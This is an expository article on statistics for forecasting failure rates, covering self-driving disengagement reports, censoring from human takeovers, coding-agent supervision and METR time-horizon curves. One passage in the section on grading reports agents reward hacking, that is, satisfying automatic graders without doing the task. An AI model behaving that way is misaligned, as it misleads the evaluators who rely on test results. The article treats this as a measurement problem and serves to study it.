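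### Scoring eight models on their own predictions

Zhao and colleagues applied eight growth models to Waymo's 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, they used every model to predict the distance to the next one, which gave them hundreds of predictions per model to check.

The software they used, called PETERS, needs the distance between successive disengagements, but the public data gave only monthly totals. They therefore kept the real monthly totals and simulated the distances by placing each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles. They repeated the random placement to see whether it affected the results.

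They first checked calibration. Suppose a model predicts that the distance to the next disengagement follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000 miles, and the car disengages after 2,000 miles. The model gave an 18% chance to a gap of 2,000 miles or less, so the prediction scores u = 0.18. Repeating this for every gap produces a list of u values between 0 and 1. If the predicted probabilities are right, the values spread out evenly, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5.

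A u-plot shows the fraction of u values at or below each number x, and it follows the diagonal when the model is well calibrated. If the true mean in the example were 5,000 miles, 75% of the u values would fall below 0.5 and the plot would bulge above the diagonal. This means the model is too optimistic, because failures come sooner than it predicts. A plot below the diagonal means the model is too pessimistic.

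Before any correction, most of the models were biased. Of the five that Zhao and colleagues plotted, Goel-Okumoto was the optimistic one, Littlewood-Verrall and a related Littlewood model were pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

The next step, recalibration, uses a model's past bias to correct its next prediction. In the example, half of the past u values fell below 0.29, so the corrected median is the distance within which the model predicts a 29% chance of a disengagement. This lowers the median from 6,930 miles to about 3,470, which is correct for a true mean of 5,000. Recalibration only helps if the bias stays the same from one stretch of testing to the next. For Waymo, it removed most of the bias in most of the models and brought their predictions closer together, but it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic.

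Calibration can hide large errors, because a u-plot ignores the order of the predictions. A model that is too optimistic for 200 disengagements and too pessimistic for the next 200 may end up near the diagonal. So Zhao and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, using the prequential likelihood ratio ("prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential"). After each gap, they divided the probability density that model A had given to the observed distance by the density from model B, then multiplied the result into a running product:

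PLR = ∏ f_A(mᵢ) / f_B(mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the i-th gap and each f uses only the gaps before it. If A predicts a mean of 5,000 miles and B a mean of 10,000, a gap of 2,000 miles multiplies the product by 1.64 and a gap of 12,000 multiplies it by 0.60. No single gap settles much. But if A is right, the product typically grows by about 21% per disengagement, and after a hundred disengagements it is in the hundreds of millions.

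On this test, four of the recalibrated models increasingly outperformed recalibrated Goel-Okumoto after the 400th disengagement, and their advantage grew at the same rate. All four predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

That estimate was close to the actual result. For an exponential distribution, a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles corresponds to a mean of about 10,100 to 11,500, and Waymo averaged 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018. The data appear to stop in November 2017, which would make the estimate a forecast, because the 528 disengagements exactly match the total in Waymo's first three reports. However, Zhao and colleagues describe the data as covering 51 months, which would run to late 2018 and make the estimate a fit.

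Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on such an estimate for safety. Safety depends on the software now in the car, and the latest update may have broken the trend. Suppose an update had raised Waymo's disengagement rate tenfold, to one in about 1,100 miles. The models would still have predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next disengagement, and adding one short gap to the record of 528 would hardly have changed that prediction. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning road tests, and use a separate method, conservative Bayesian inference, for claims about crashes and deaths.

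### Four companies over two years

Starting in December 2017, the reports gave the date of each disengagement. Hong and colleagues used two years of these dates for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Pan and colleagues later reanalyzed the same files, which run only to November 2019 according to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). The last column below converts Pan and colleagues' monthly trends into yearly ones, with 95% intervals.

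| | Cars | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Yearly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | −22% (−47% to +13%) |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | −58% (−68% to −44%) |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −83% (−94% to −53%) |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +10% (−36% to +89%) |

Both teams let the rate per mile change with the calendar date, whereas Merkel and Zhao and colleagues let it change with miles driven. This matters for forecasting because, in a calendar model, a company keeps improving even if it parks its fleet for a year.

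Hong and colleagues fitted Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves by maximum likelihood. To check whether any of these shapes was adequate, they also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made by adding smooth rising pieces. The weights on the pieces cannot be negative, so the expected total of disengagements never falls, but the rate can rise and fall to fit the data. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters, so lower is better.

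For Waymo, the three standard curves scored between 2,769.7 and 2,770.6, so two years of data with 224 disengagements were not enough to distinguish them. The spline scored better, at 2,756.2. Waymo's rate evidently had bends that none of the standard curves could follow, although all three stayed inside the spline's 95% band. The spline does not help with the forecast, because its shape comes entirely from the period that the data cover.

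None of the standard curves fitted Pony AI's record well. Its estimated disengagement rate fell a hundredfold, from 10 per thousand miles to 0.1. But every disengagement in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. With so few early miles, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. A constant rate, meaning no improvement, fitted Zoox's record best. Within each company, Hong and colleagues found no sign that some cars were more failure-prone than others.

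They concluded that reliability was improving overall, and estimated that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles over the period. Pan and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether each company's decline was larger than chance would produce. They totaled each company's disengagements by month and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate per mile.

In a Poisson process, the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. Waymo's counts had about twice that variance, and Pony AI's had three times. Such overdispersion can arise when disengagements come in clusters or when the fleet or its routes change. Pan and colleagues allowed for it by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the ratio of variance to mean. Waymo's estimated trend was −2.1% a month, and the correction raised its standard error from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, so the trend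 was no longer distinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI were still clearly improving after the correction.

The yearly figures support the caution about Waymo. Waymo had about 115 disengagements in 1.27 million miles, then about 110 in 1.45 million. Even with no overdispersion, the observed rates in two years with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five. Pan and colleagues advise whoever runs such a program to keep monitoring and not to report progress yet.

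### How the 2019 fits held up

Hong and colleagues published the parameters of their best curve for each company, so the curves can be extended to later dates. Each forecast below multiplies the rate on a company's curve by the miles the company later reported.

| | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | 25 | 21 |
| Cruise, 2020 | 20 | 27 |
| Pony AI, 2020 | 14 | 21 |
| Zoox, 2020 | 61 | 63 |
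| Waymo, 2021 | 42 | 292 |
| Waymo, 2023 | 11 | 212 |
| Zoox, 2023 | 421 | 4 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 2 | 174 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 720 | 20 |

The curves' predictions for the first year were close, even though the pandemic stopped much of the testing. They predicted 120 disengagements across the four companies, and the companies reported 132. Pan and colleagues' straight line for Cruise was even closer. Extended by a year, with the miles spread evenly over each year, it gives 26 disengagements, or one about every 29,000 miles. Cruise reported 27, or one every 28,520 miles.

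After that, the forecasts became useless, missing in both directions. Waymo's Gompertz curve levels off, which implies one disengagement in about two million miles by 2025, a rate a hundred times lower than the company reported. Zoox's flat line was almost exactly right for 2020 but a hundred times too pessimistic for 2023, when Zoox reported four disengagements in 710,409 miles. Some of that gap may reflect reporting, since The Robot Report notes that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. Cruise, for example, reported none for 2023, the year it lost its permits.

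For Waymo, a constant-rate forecast would have been more accurate. Someone who read Pan and colleagues' result as "no proven improvement" and kept the 2018–2019 average rate would have predicted 303 disengagements in 2023 and 277 in 2025. Those forecasts are 43% and 59% too high, but far closer than the growth model's 11 and 2.

The 2021 jump in Waymo's disengagement rate is the hardest part of its record for these models to fit, because a standard concave curve with improving reliability only allows the rate to fall. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) studied Waymo's San Francisco cars from this period. Among cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, disengagements due to software problems first became more frequent and then, after about six months, much rarer. A power law fitted this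 pattern poorly, and they concluded that it could not support a forecast. Disengagements due to perception problems, where the sensors fail to detect objects accurately, showed no such improvement and became more frequent in cars with over 18,000 miles.

Nuro's record shows how little warning a trend can give of a reversal. The company averaged 1,028 miles per disengagement in 2018, according to The Robot Report, and 2,022 in 2019 and 5,034 in 2020, according to Crowe. If the average had kept growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, it would have reached about 267,000 miles by 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a release from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the company's robotaxi plans, instead puts it at 2,044 miles in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Even a forecaster who ignored the old trend and assumed that 2025 would be like 2024 would have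 expected 77 disengagements over the 157,561 miles Nuro drove in 2025, but the company reported 244.

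## What gets recorded as a failure, and what is censored

Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025. We can't tell from this count how many times a car was about to crash, because each disengagement stopped the automated system before it finished what it was doing.

A takeover is therefore a censored observation, meaning we know only that no failure had happened by some point, not when one would have happened. If a driver takes over after 3,000 miles, we know the car went 3,000 miles without failing, but not how much farther it would have gone before it failed.

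Survival models routinely handle censoring, provided the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the failure was. A drive that ends because the driver's shift is over meets that condition, but a takeover usually violates it because people take over when they expect trouble, a problem statisticians call informative censoring.

### Fewer interventions, same failures

Suppose people supervise an agent that would fail 10 times in every 1,000 hours if left alone (the numbers are invented). At first the supervisors are nervous and step in 40 times in 1,000 hours. This prevents all 10 failures, but the other 30 interventions are unnecessary. Over the next 1,000 hours the agent gets no better, but the supervisors relax. They step in 20 times, prevent 8 failures and miss 2.

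| | First 1,000 hours | Second 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 40 | 20 |
| Interventions that prevented a failure | 10 | 8 |
| Failures that nobody prevented | 0 | 2 |
| Failures if nobody had supervised | 10 | 10 |

The true failure rate was 10 per 1,000 hours throughout, but only the first and third rows appear in the company's log. A forecaster who counts interventions as failures concludes that the rate has halved. One who treats interventions as ordinary censoring divides the unprevented failures by the hours and concludes that the rate has risen from 0 to 2 per 1,000 hours.

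Extending the first forecaster's trend gives 10 interventions in the third block and 5 in the fourth. If the agent still hasn't improved by then, supervisors who step in only 5 times must let at least 5 failures through. The block with the fewest recorded interventions would then be the one in which the most failures reached customers.

If each intervention prevented at most one failure, then without supervision the agent would have failed between 0 and 40 times in the first block and between 2 and 22 times in the second, so its unsupervised failure rate could have fallen, risen or stayed the same. More generally, supervisors who step in when they sense trouble produce the same log as supervisors who step in at random while watching a more reliable agent. Distinguishing the two cases takes information from outside the log, which a longer log would not provide.

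The most direct source is replay, in which engineers reconstruct the moment of takeover in a simulator and let the system carry on. If they replay 20 of the first 40 interventions, chosen at random, and 5 end in failure, the estimate for all 40 is 10 failures. For a car, replay requires a full sensor recording and simulated road users who react realistically. It should often be easier for a software agent, because engineers can save its files and conversation and let a copy finish the job where it can do no harm.

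Another correction, inverse probability of censoring weighting, gives extra weight to the cases that people left alone so that they also represent the ones people interrupted. Say the refund agent receives 40 claims without a receipt. Clerks take over 20 immediately, and the agent gets 4 of the other 20 wrong. If the two groups are alike, the agent would have got about 4 of the interrupted claims wrong too, so each claim the clerks left alone counts double. The method requires a record of what prompted the clerks to step in. If they took over claims that looked suspicious and nobody recorded what made them suspicious, the estimated failure rate will be too low.

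A company can also test its supervisors by showing them the same recorded situations every few months and asking when they would step in. If they intervene half as often on identical recordings, the fall from 40 to 20 is not evidence that the agent has changed. This test shows whether the trend is worth fitting, though it doesn't give the true failure rate.

### Who switches the system off, and who counts it

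Waymo's record included both disengagements triggered by the car's self-checks and ones initiated by safety drivers. The number triggered by self-checks depends on how sensitive those checks are. Adding a check for dirty camera lenses makes the car safer but raises the count, while relaxing an oversensitive check lowers the count without repairing anything. Waymo's 89% fall in detected faults in one year could therefore include both repaired faults and retuned checks, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

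The number of driver-initiated disengagements depends on how cautious the driver is and what the company has told drivers to do. California required companies to report any deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would therefore have reported a worse figure than one that told them to wait. News outlets use these public figures to compare companies, although the California DMV says the reports are not designed for that.

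Companies have a reason to report fewer disengagements, and they can do it without lying. They can instruct drivers to wait longer before taking over, test on easier routes, or interpret the definition of a disengagement narrowly. All of these would look like reliability growth to someone fitting a curve to the reports.

Companies can also move miles out of the record. The reports exclude miles driven on private roads, in other states, in simulation, or under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Suppose a company drives 800,000 test miles a year on familiar streets, with one disengagement every 50,000 miles. It drives another 200,000 on new streets, with one every 5,000. It reports 56 disengagements, or one every 17,900 miles. The next year it gets a deployment permit for the familiar streets, which drop out of its report. It now reports one disengagement every 5,000 miles,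 although its cars drive as they did before.

Analysts can correct for changes in where a company tests its cars by comparing each area's disengagement rate only with earlier rates in the same area, but they need the miles driven in each area as well as the disengagements. If a company moves all its driving on familiar streets into commercial service, the reports will no longer include data from those streets to compare.

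### California's new definition

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures and other events (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and others take effect later.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that, for test drives, companies must report only takeovers made in response to a system failure. A reportable system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV dropped the old reports because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real faults and so "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had also argued that reporting every routine deactivation could be burdensome.

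The regulator is right that a precautionary takeover is poor evidence of danger. But the new count still depends on a person taking over, and now also on someone deciding why. If a driver takes over because the car misjudged a gap in traffic while every component was working normally, one company might call that a malfunction and another might not. Companies also have the same reason as before to prefer the classification that gives a lower count.

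Some of the other new measures depend less on judgment. The regulator's February proposal defined a hard-braking event as a loss of at least 3 meters per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A car's sensors can record that without relying on the driver's opinion. The proposal also covered crashes, traffic violations and driverless cars that get stuck. It would require companies to report their miles in both testing and deployment, bringing commercial driving back into the record.

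The change in definition breaks the series, and anyone fitting a trend could easily mistake it for several years of progress. Waymo's 2023 report shows 17,311 miles per disengagement for that year. Counting only the 21 disengagements that drivers did not initiate would have raised the figure to about 175,000. The new category won't match that split exactly, because a driver may initiate a disengagement in response to a fault.

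To join the two series properly, analysts would need a period in which companies reported under both definitions. Without one, they could reclassify the old disengagements using the old reports, which describe the circumstances of each one. But companies wrote those descriptions for another purpose, and many may be too vague for this.

Resetting the mileage to zero when the new reports begin causes a different error. Suppose a company's failures follow a power law with β = 0.5, and the new reports cover miles 5 million to 10 million. An analyst who resets the mileage will get a β of about 0.92 on average, which looks like almost no improvement. The analyst can correct this by fitting the model with the record starting at mile 5 million, a standard adjustment for left truncation. This adjustment requires only the earlier mileage, which is in the old reports.

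Some companies may not produce enough test data to fit a trend. The new rules require 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a light vehicle can move to driverless testing. At Waymo's 2025 rate, a car would disengage two or three times in that distance.

### Approvals, interruptions and budgets

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate at 93%. A rise to 97% could mean that the agent was proposing fewer bad actions or that users had stopped reading the requests.

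Anthropic studied this behavior in early 2026, and the results show how much supervision can vary. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does in response to one message.)

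Counting those interruptions as failures would make the agent look nearly twice as unreliable for the people who knew it best. The difference more likely comes from how they supervised it. They had stopped checking each step and instead watched the work, stopping it when something looked wrong. They may also have given the agent harder jobs. The change in supervision could make a constant failure rate look worse, the opposite of what happened in the invented example.

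The longest stretches of uninterrupted work have a similar problem. They grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, but the growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation, according to the summary posted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The study's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust". Extrapolating that curve would partly forecast how much people will trust the agent rather than how reliable it will be.

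AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions about twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses resemble disengagements initiated by a self-driving car rather than its driver. Pan and colleagues would count an agent that stops for help as successful, but a customer who wanted the job done overnight might not. A forecaster has to choose one rule for counting these pauses and apply it to every version of the agent.

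Collecting more sessions does not show how the interrupted ones would have ended. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. A company with that much data could replay a random sample of the interrupted jobs, but outsiders have neither the saved sessions nor the means to rerun them.

People also choose which jobs enter the record. When METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help with them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, and calls the trial method unreliable. In ordinary use, people may instead keep the jobs they don't trust an agent to do. The agent's failure rate then covers only the easier work, and can rise when people start handing over the harder jobs.

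Controlled tests avoid most of these problems because nobody intervenes, but they have time and cost limits. Suppose an agent attempts 100 jobs with a budget of $10 for each. It completes 60 correctly, gets 20 wrong, and runs out of money before finishing the other 20. Its failure rate is 40% if the unfinished jobs count as failures and 25% if the tester discards them. With unlimited money, the rate would be between 20% and 40%.

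If the tester doubles the budget and 10 of the unfinished jobs now succeed, the measured failure rate falls from 40% to 30% with no change in the agent. METR limits the tokens and time for its test runs and checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens. A tester who records how much of the budget each run used and why it ended can calculate the success rate at any smaller budget, and can then compare old and new agents at the same budget.

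### Wrong grades and unnoticed failures

A completed run still needs a grade. Agents sometimes satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Graders can also pass ordinary work that isn't good enough. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR found that about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, were not good enough to merge.

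Errors in the other direction matter more as failures become rare. Let f be the true failure rate, m the share of real failures that the grader passes, and w the share of correct answers that it fails. The measured failure rate is then

f(1 − m) + (1 − f)w.

If 20% of failures are missed (m) and 1% of successes are wrongly recorded as failures (w), an agent that fails 10% of the time has a measured failure rate of 8.9%. If its true rate falls to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 1.8%, so a tenfold improvement is recorded as roughly fivefold. The measured rate cannot fall below 1%, even if the agent never fails.

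METR (2026) applies this to time horizons in a January note. Measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly graded. With more faulty tasks, every agent's success rate might level off at 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

If m and w are known, the formula can be solved for f. Estimating m and w requires people to recheck a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. Checking only the suspicious runs will correct some grades, but it can't show how many of the other runs were graded wrongly.

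In real use there may be no grader, and a customer may never notice that a refund was $4 short. One way to estimate how many failures go unnoticed is to have two people check the same jobs independently. If one finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they found 16, so they both missed about 4. The estimate is too low if some failures are hard for anyone to spot.

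Delays in discovering failures can make an agent appear to improve when its failure rate is constant. Suppose an agent causes 10 failures every month. Customers discover 5 of them in the month they happen, 3 in the next month and 2 in the month after that. At the end of any month, the log shows 10, 8 and 5 failures for the last three months, so a curve fitted to those counts would always show improvement. Dividing each count by the share of failures that customers normally discover by that age (100%, 80% and 50%) recovers the true figure of 10 per month. This correction requires the log to record both when each failure happened and when someone found it.

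### When the test suite is too easy

Test suites also censor the best agents' results. METR can find an agent's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, only if the suite includes tasks long enough for the agent to fail. None of METR's roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that only 19 had an estimated length above 8 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

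METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its published results in May 2026, but reported only that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The estimates become unstable because the time horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% success, is longer than most of the tasks tested. For example, an agent might succeed on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. For this agent, they fall from 1.39 at 4 hours to 0.85 at 16 and reach zero, which is a 50% success rate, at about 140 hours. If the agent had instead succeeded on 85% of the 4-hour tasks, its horizon would be 60 hours, and if it had succeeded on 75%, its horizon would be 1,700 hours.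 With only 20 4-hour tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about nine percentage points, which is larger than either of these changes.

Oddly, doing better on the 4-hour tasks shortens the agent's horizon, because it makes the line through the two points steeper. The same happens with real data. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves gave estimates that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did well.

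A ceiling can also make a trend appear to slow. If five successive agents have true horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, but the suite cannot measure anything above 16, entering the last agent as 16 hours gives a fitted line of 0.8 doublings per release instead of one. Leaving out every agent that reaches the ceiling also flattens the line when measurements are noisy, because it removes agents that scored high by luck and keeps those that scored low by luck.

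The standard correction is censored regression, often called a Tobit model. An agent with a measured horizon contributes the probability density of that value to the likelihood, as in an ordinary fit. An agent whose horizon is known only to be above 16 hours contributes the probability of a horizon above 16 hours. The forecaster has to know which agents hit the ceiling and where it was, and assume how the horizons scatter around the trend. The method removes the false slowdown, but it can't detect a real change above the ceiling, because agents with 20-hour and 200-hour horizons look much the same there.

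Leaving agents out of the results may also censor the data. METR's list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when it added Mythos Preview. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes a result once it has an estimate it can stand behind. If it skips some agents because they are too capable for its task suite to measure, a trend line fitted to the rest will be too flat. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

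Only longer tasks can fix the ceiling itself, and each new task needs a human completion time.

### Human times are censored too

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

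Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task, in 3 and 5 hours, and two others give up, after 6 and 8. The geometric mean of the successes is 3.9 hours, although half the group worked longer than that without finishing. Survival analysis treats each failed attempt as a lower bound on the time that person would have needed. If completion times follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that METR estimates for its human testers, the most likely median is about 7 hours.

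METR agrees that accounting for failed attempts would increase its task lengths, but it left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This only partly justifies leaving them out, because a person who quits for an unrelated reason after six hours of real work has still shown that six hours was not enough for them. Survival analysis gives wrong estimates if people spend part of the time not working, and its estimates are too short if people quit because they can see that they are nowhere near finishing. The correction therefore requires knowing how long each failed attempt lasted and why it ended.

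*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Making every task 40% longer raises every agent's horizon by 40%, which shifts the trend line upward without changing its slope. Agents would be forecast to reach a particular horizon somewhat earlier, but the estimated pace of progress would hardly change.

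Random error in the task lengths has the opposite effect. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there because the people who attempted them were unusually slow or the expert guessed too high, and an agent that solves those tasks gets too much credit. METR estimated the effect with SIMEX, which adds noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. By this estimate, correcting for the noise might lower the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. SIMEX requires an estimate of the existing noise, which has to come from tasks with several successful human attempts, or with both a measured time and an expert's estimate.

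Taken at face value, a 30% reduction would roughly cancel the increase from counting failed attempts. The best agents' horizons would then be between 10% lower and 3% higher than published. Applying only one of the corrections could therefore make the estimates less accurate than applying neither.

Neither correction accounts for the possibility that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. Their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, which would understate recent agents' progress. Unlike an equal error in every task length, this could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this, which would show who attempted each task.

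## How an AI agent's failure rate depends on task length

Forecasters usually quote time horizons at 50% success, but few companies would let an agent handle refunds if it got half of them wrong. A company that needs 99% success has to know how quickly an agent's failure rate falls as its tasks get shorter. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person an hour. It would reach 99% success on tasks that take a person 52 seconds, 36 seconds or 3 seconds, depending on which of three common curves describes how its success rate changes with task length.

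### The curve behind a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single-step questions that take people 30 seconds or less, such as which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others were software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and each try counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this curve to each agent's results:

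P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitted parameters are h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. If h is one hour and β is 1, the odds are 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks, 1 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 1 to 2 on two-hour tasks. Statisticians call the curve log-logistic because it is a logistic function of the logarithm of time.

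Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t_p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They considered their data too limited to measure a 95% horizon.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so results on very easy tasks affect every horizon. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the best fit becomes much flatter. In METR's analysis, removing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks shortened its 50% horizon but, because the curve became steeper, almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which flattened all the curves slightly. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

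### Ord's half-life

The log-logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents have a constant hazard rate. If a task is a long chain of steps, the agent has to get every step right, and each minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, then

P(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h).

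The same formula gave the refund agent's chance of finishing a shift, but here it uses minutes of human work instead of hours of operation. The 50% horizon h becomes a half-life. If h is one hour, a two-hour task amounts to two one-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has a 25% chance of completing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks should succeed on 81% of twenty-minute tasks and 66% of forty-minute tasks.

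The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord drew this curve over METR's plots for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well overall as the log-logistic, with one free parameter instead of two. He thought that if the model was right, agents were probably bad at recovering from their mistakes. The best AI model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, below the predicted 0.32, though Ord considered the difference within the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found a four-to-sixfold gap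 between the two horizons across models, which is also wider than the threefold gap Ord predicted.

The human results departed further from a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would imply success rates of 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Ord's paper gives the predicted rates as 12.5% and 6.25%, because it halves the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the curve might look this way because it pools people of different ability.

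### Hamilton's Weibull curves

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the next simplest survival curve, the Weibull:

P(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ < 1, and rises if κ > 1. If κ is 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% if κ is 1.

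Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people. (Ruiqi Zhao is not the Zhao of the Waymo study.) κ hardly changed as models improved. The improvement came from changes in the scale parameter, which lowered the hazard throughout the task.

These results changed Ord's mind. On February 4, 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter, κ, was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which also implies a κ below 1, between 0.82 and 0.63.

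If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people's lower κ would make them succeed more often than agents on very long tasks but less often on very short ones. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.37 and a 50% point at 1.5 hours predicts 22% success at twelve hours, which agrees with the human results. But it also predicts that people reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than 0.06 seconds, which is too little time to read a question, so the curve is meaningless for very short tasks.

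### The 99% horizon of a one-hour agent

All three curves below pass through 50% success at 60 minutes.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20% | 2.3 hours | 4.1 hours | 4 hours |

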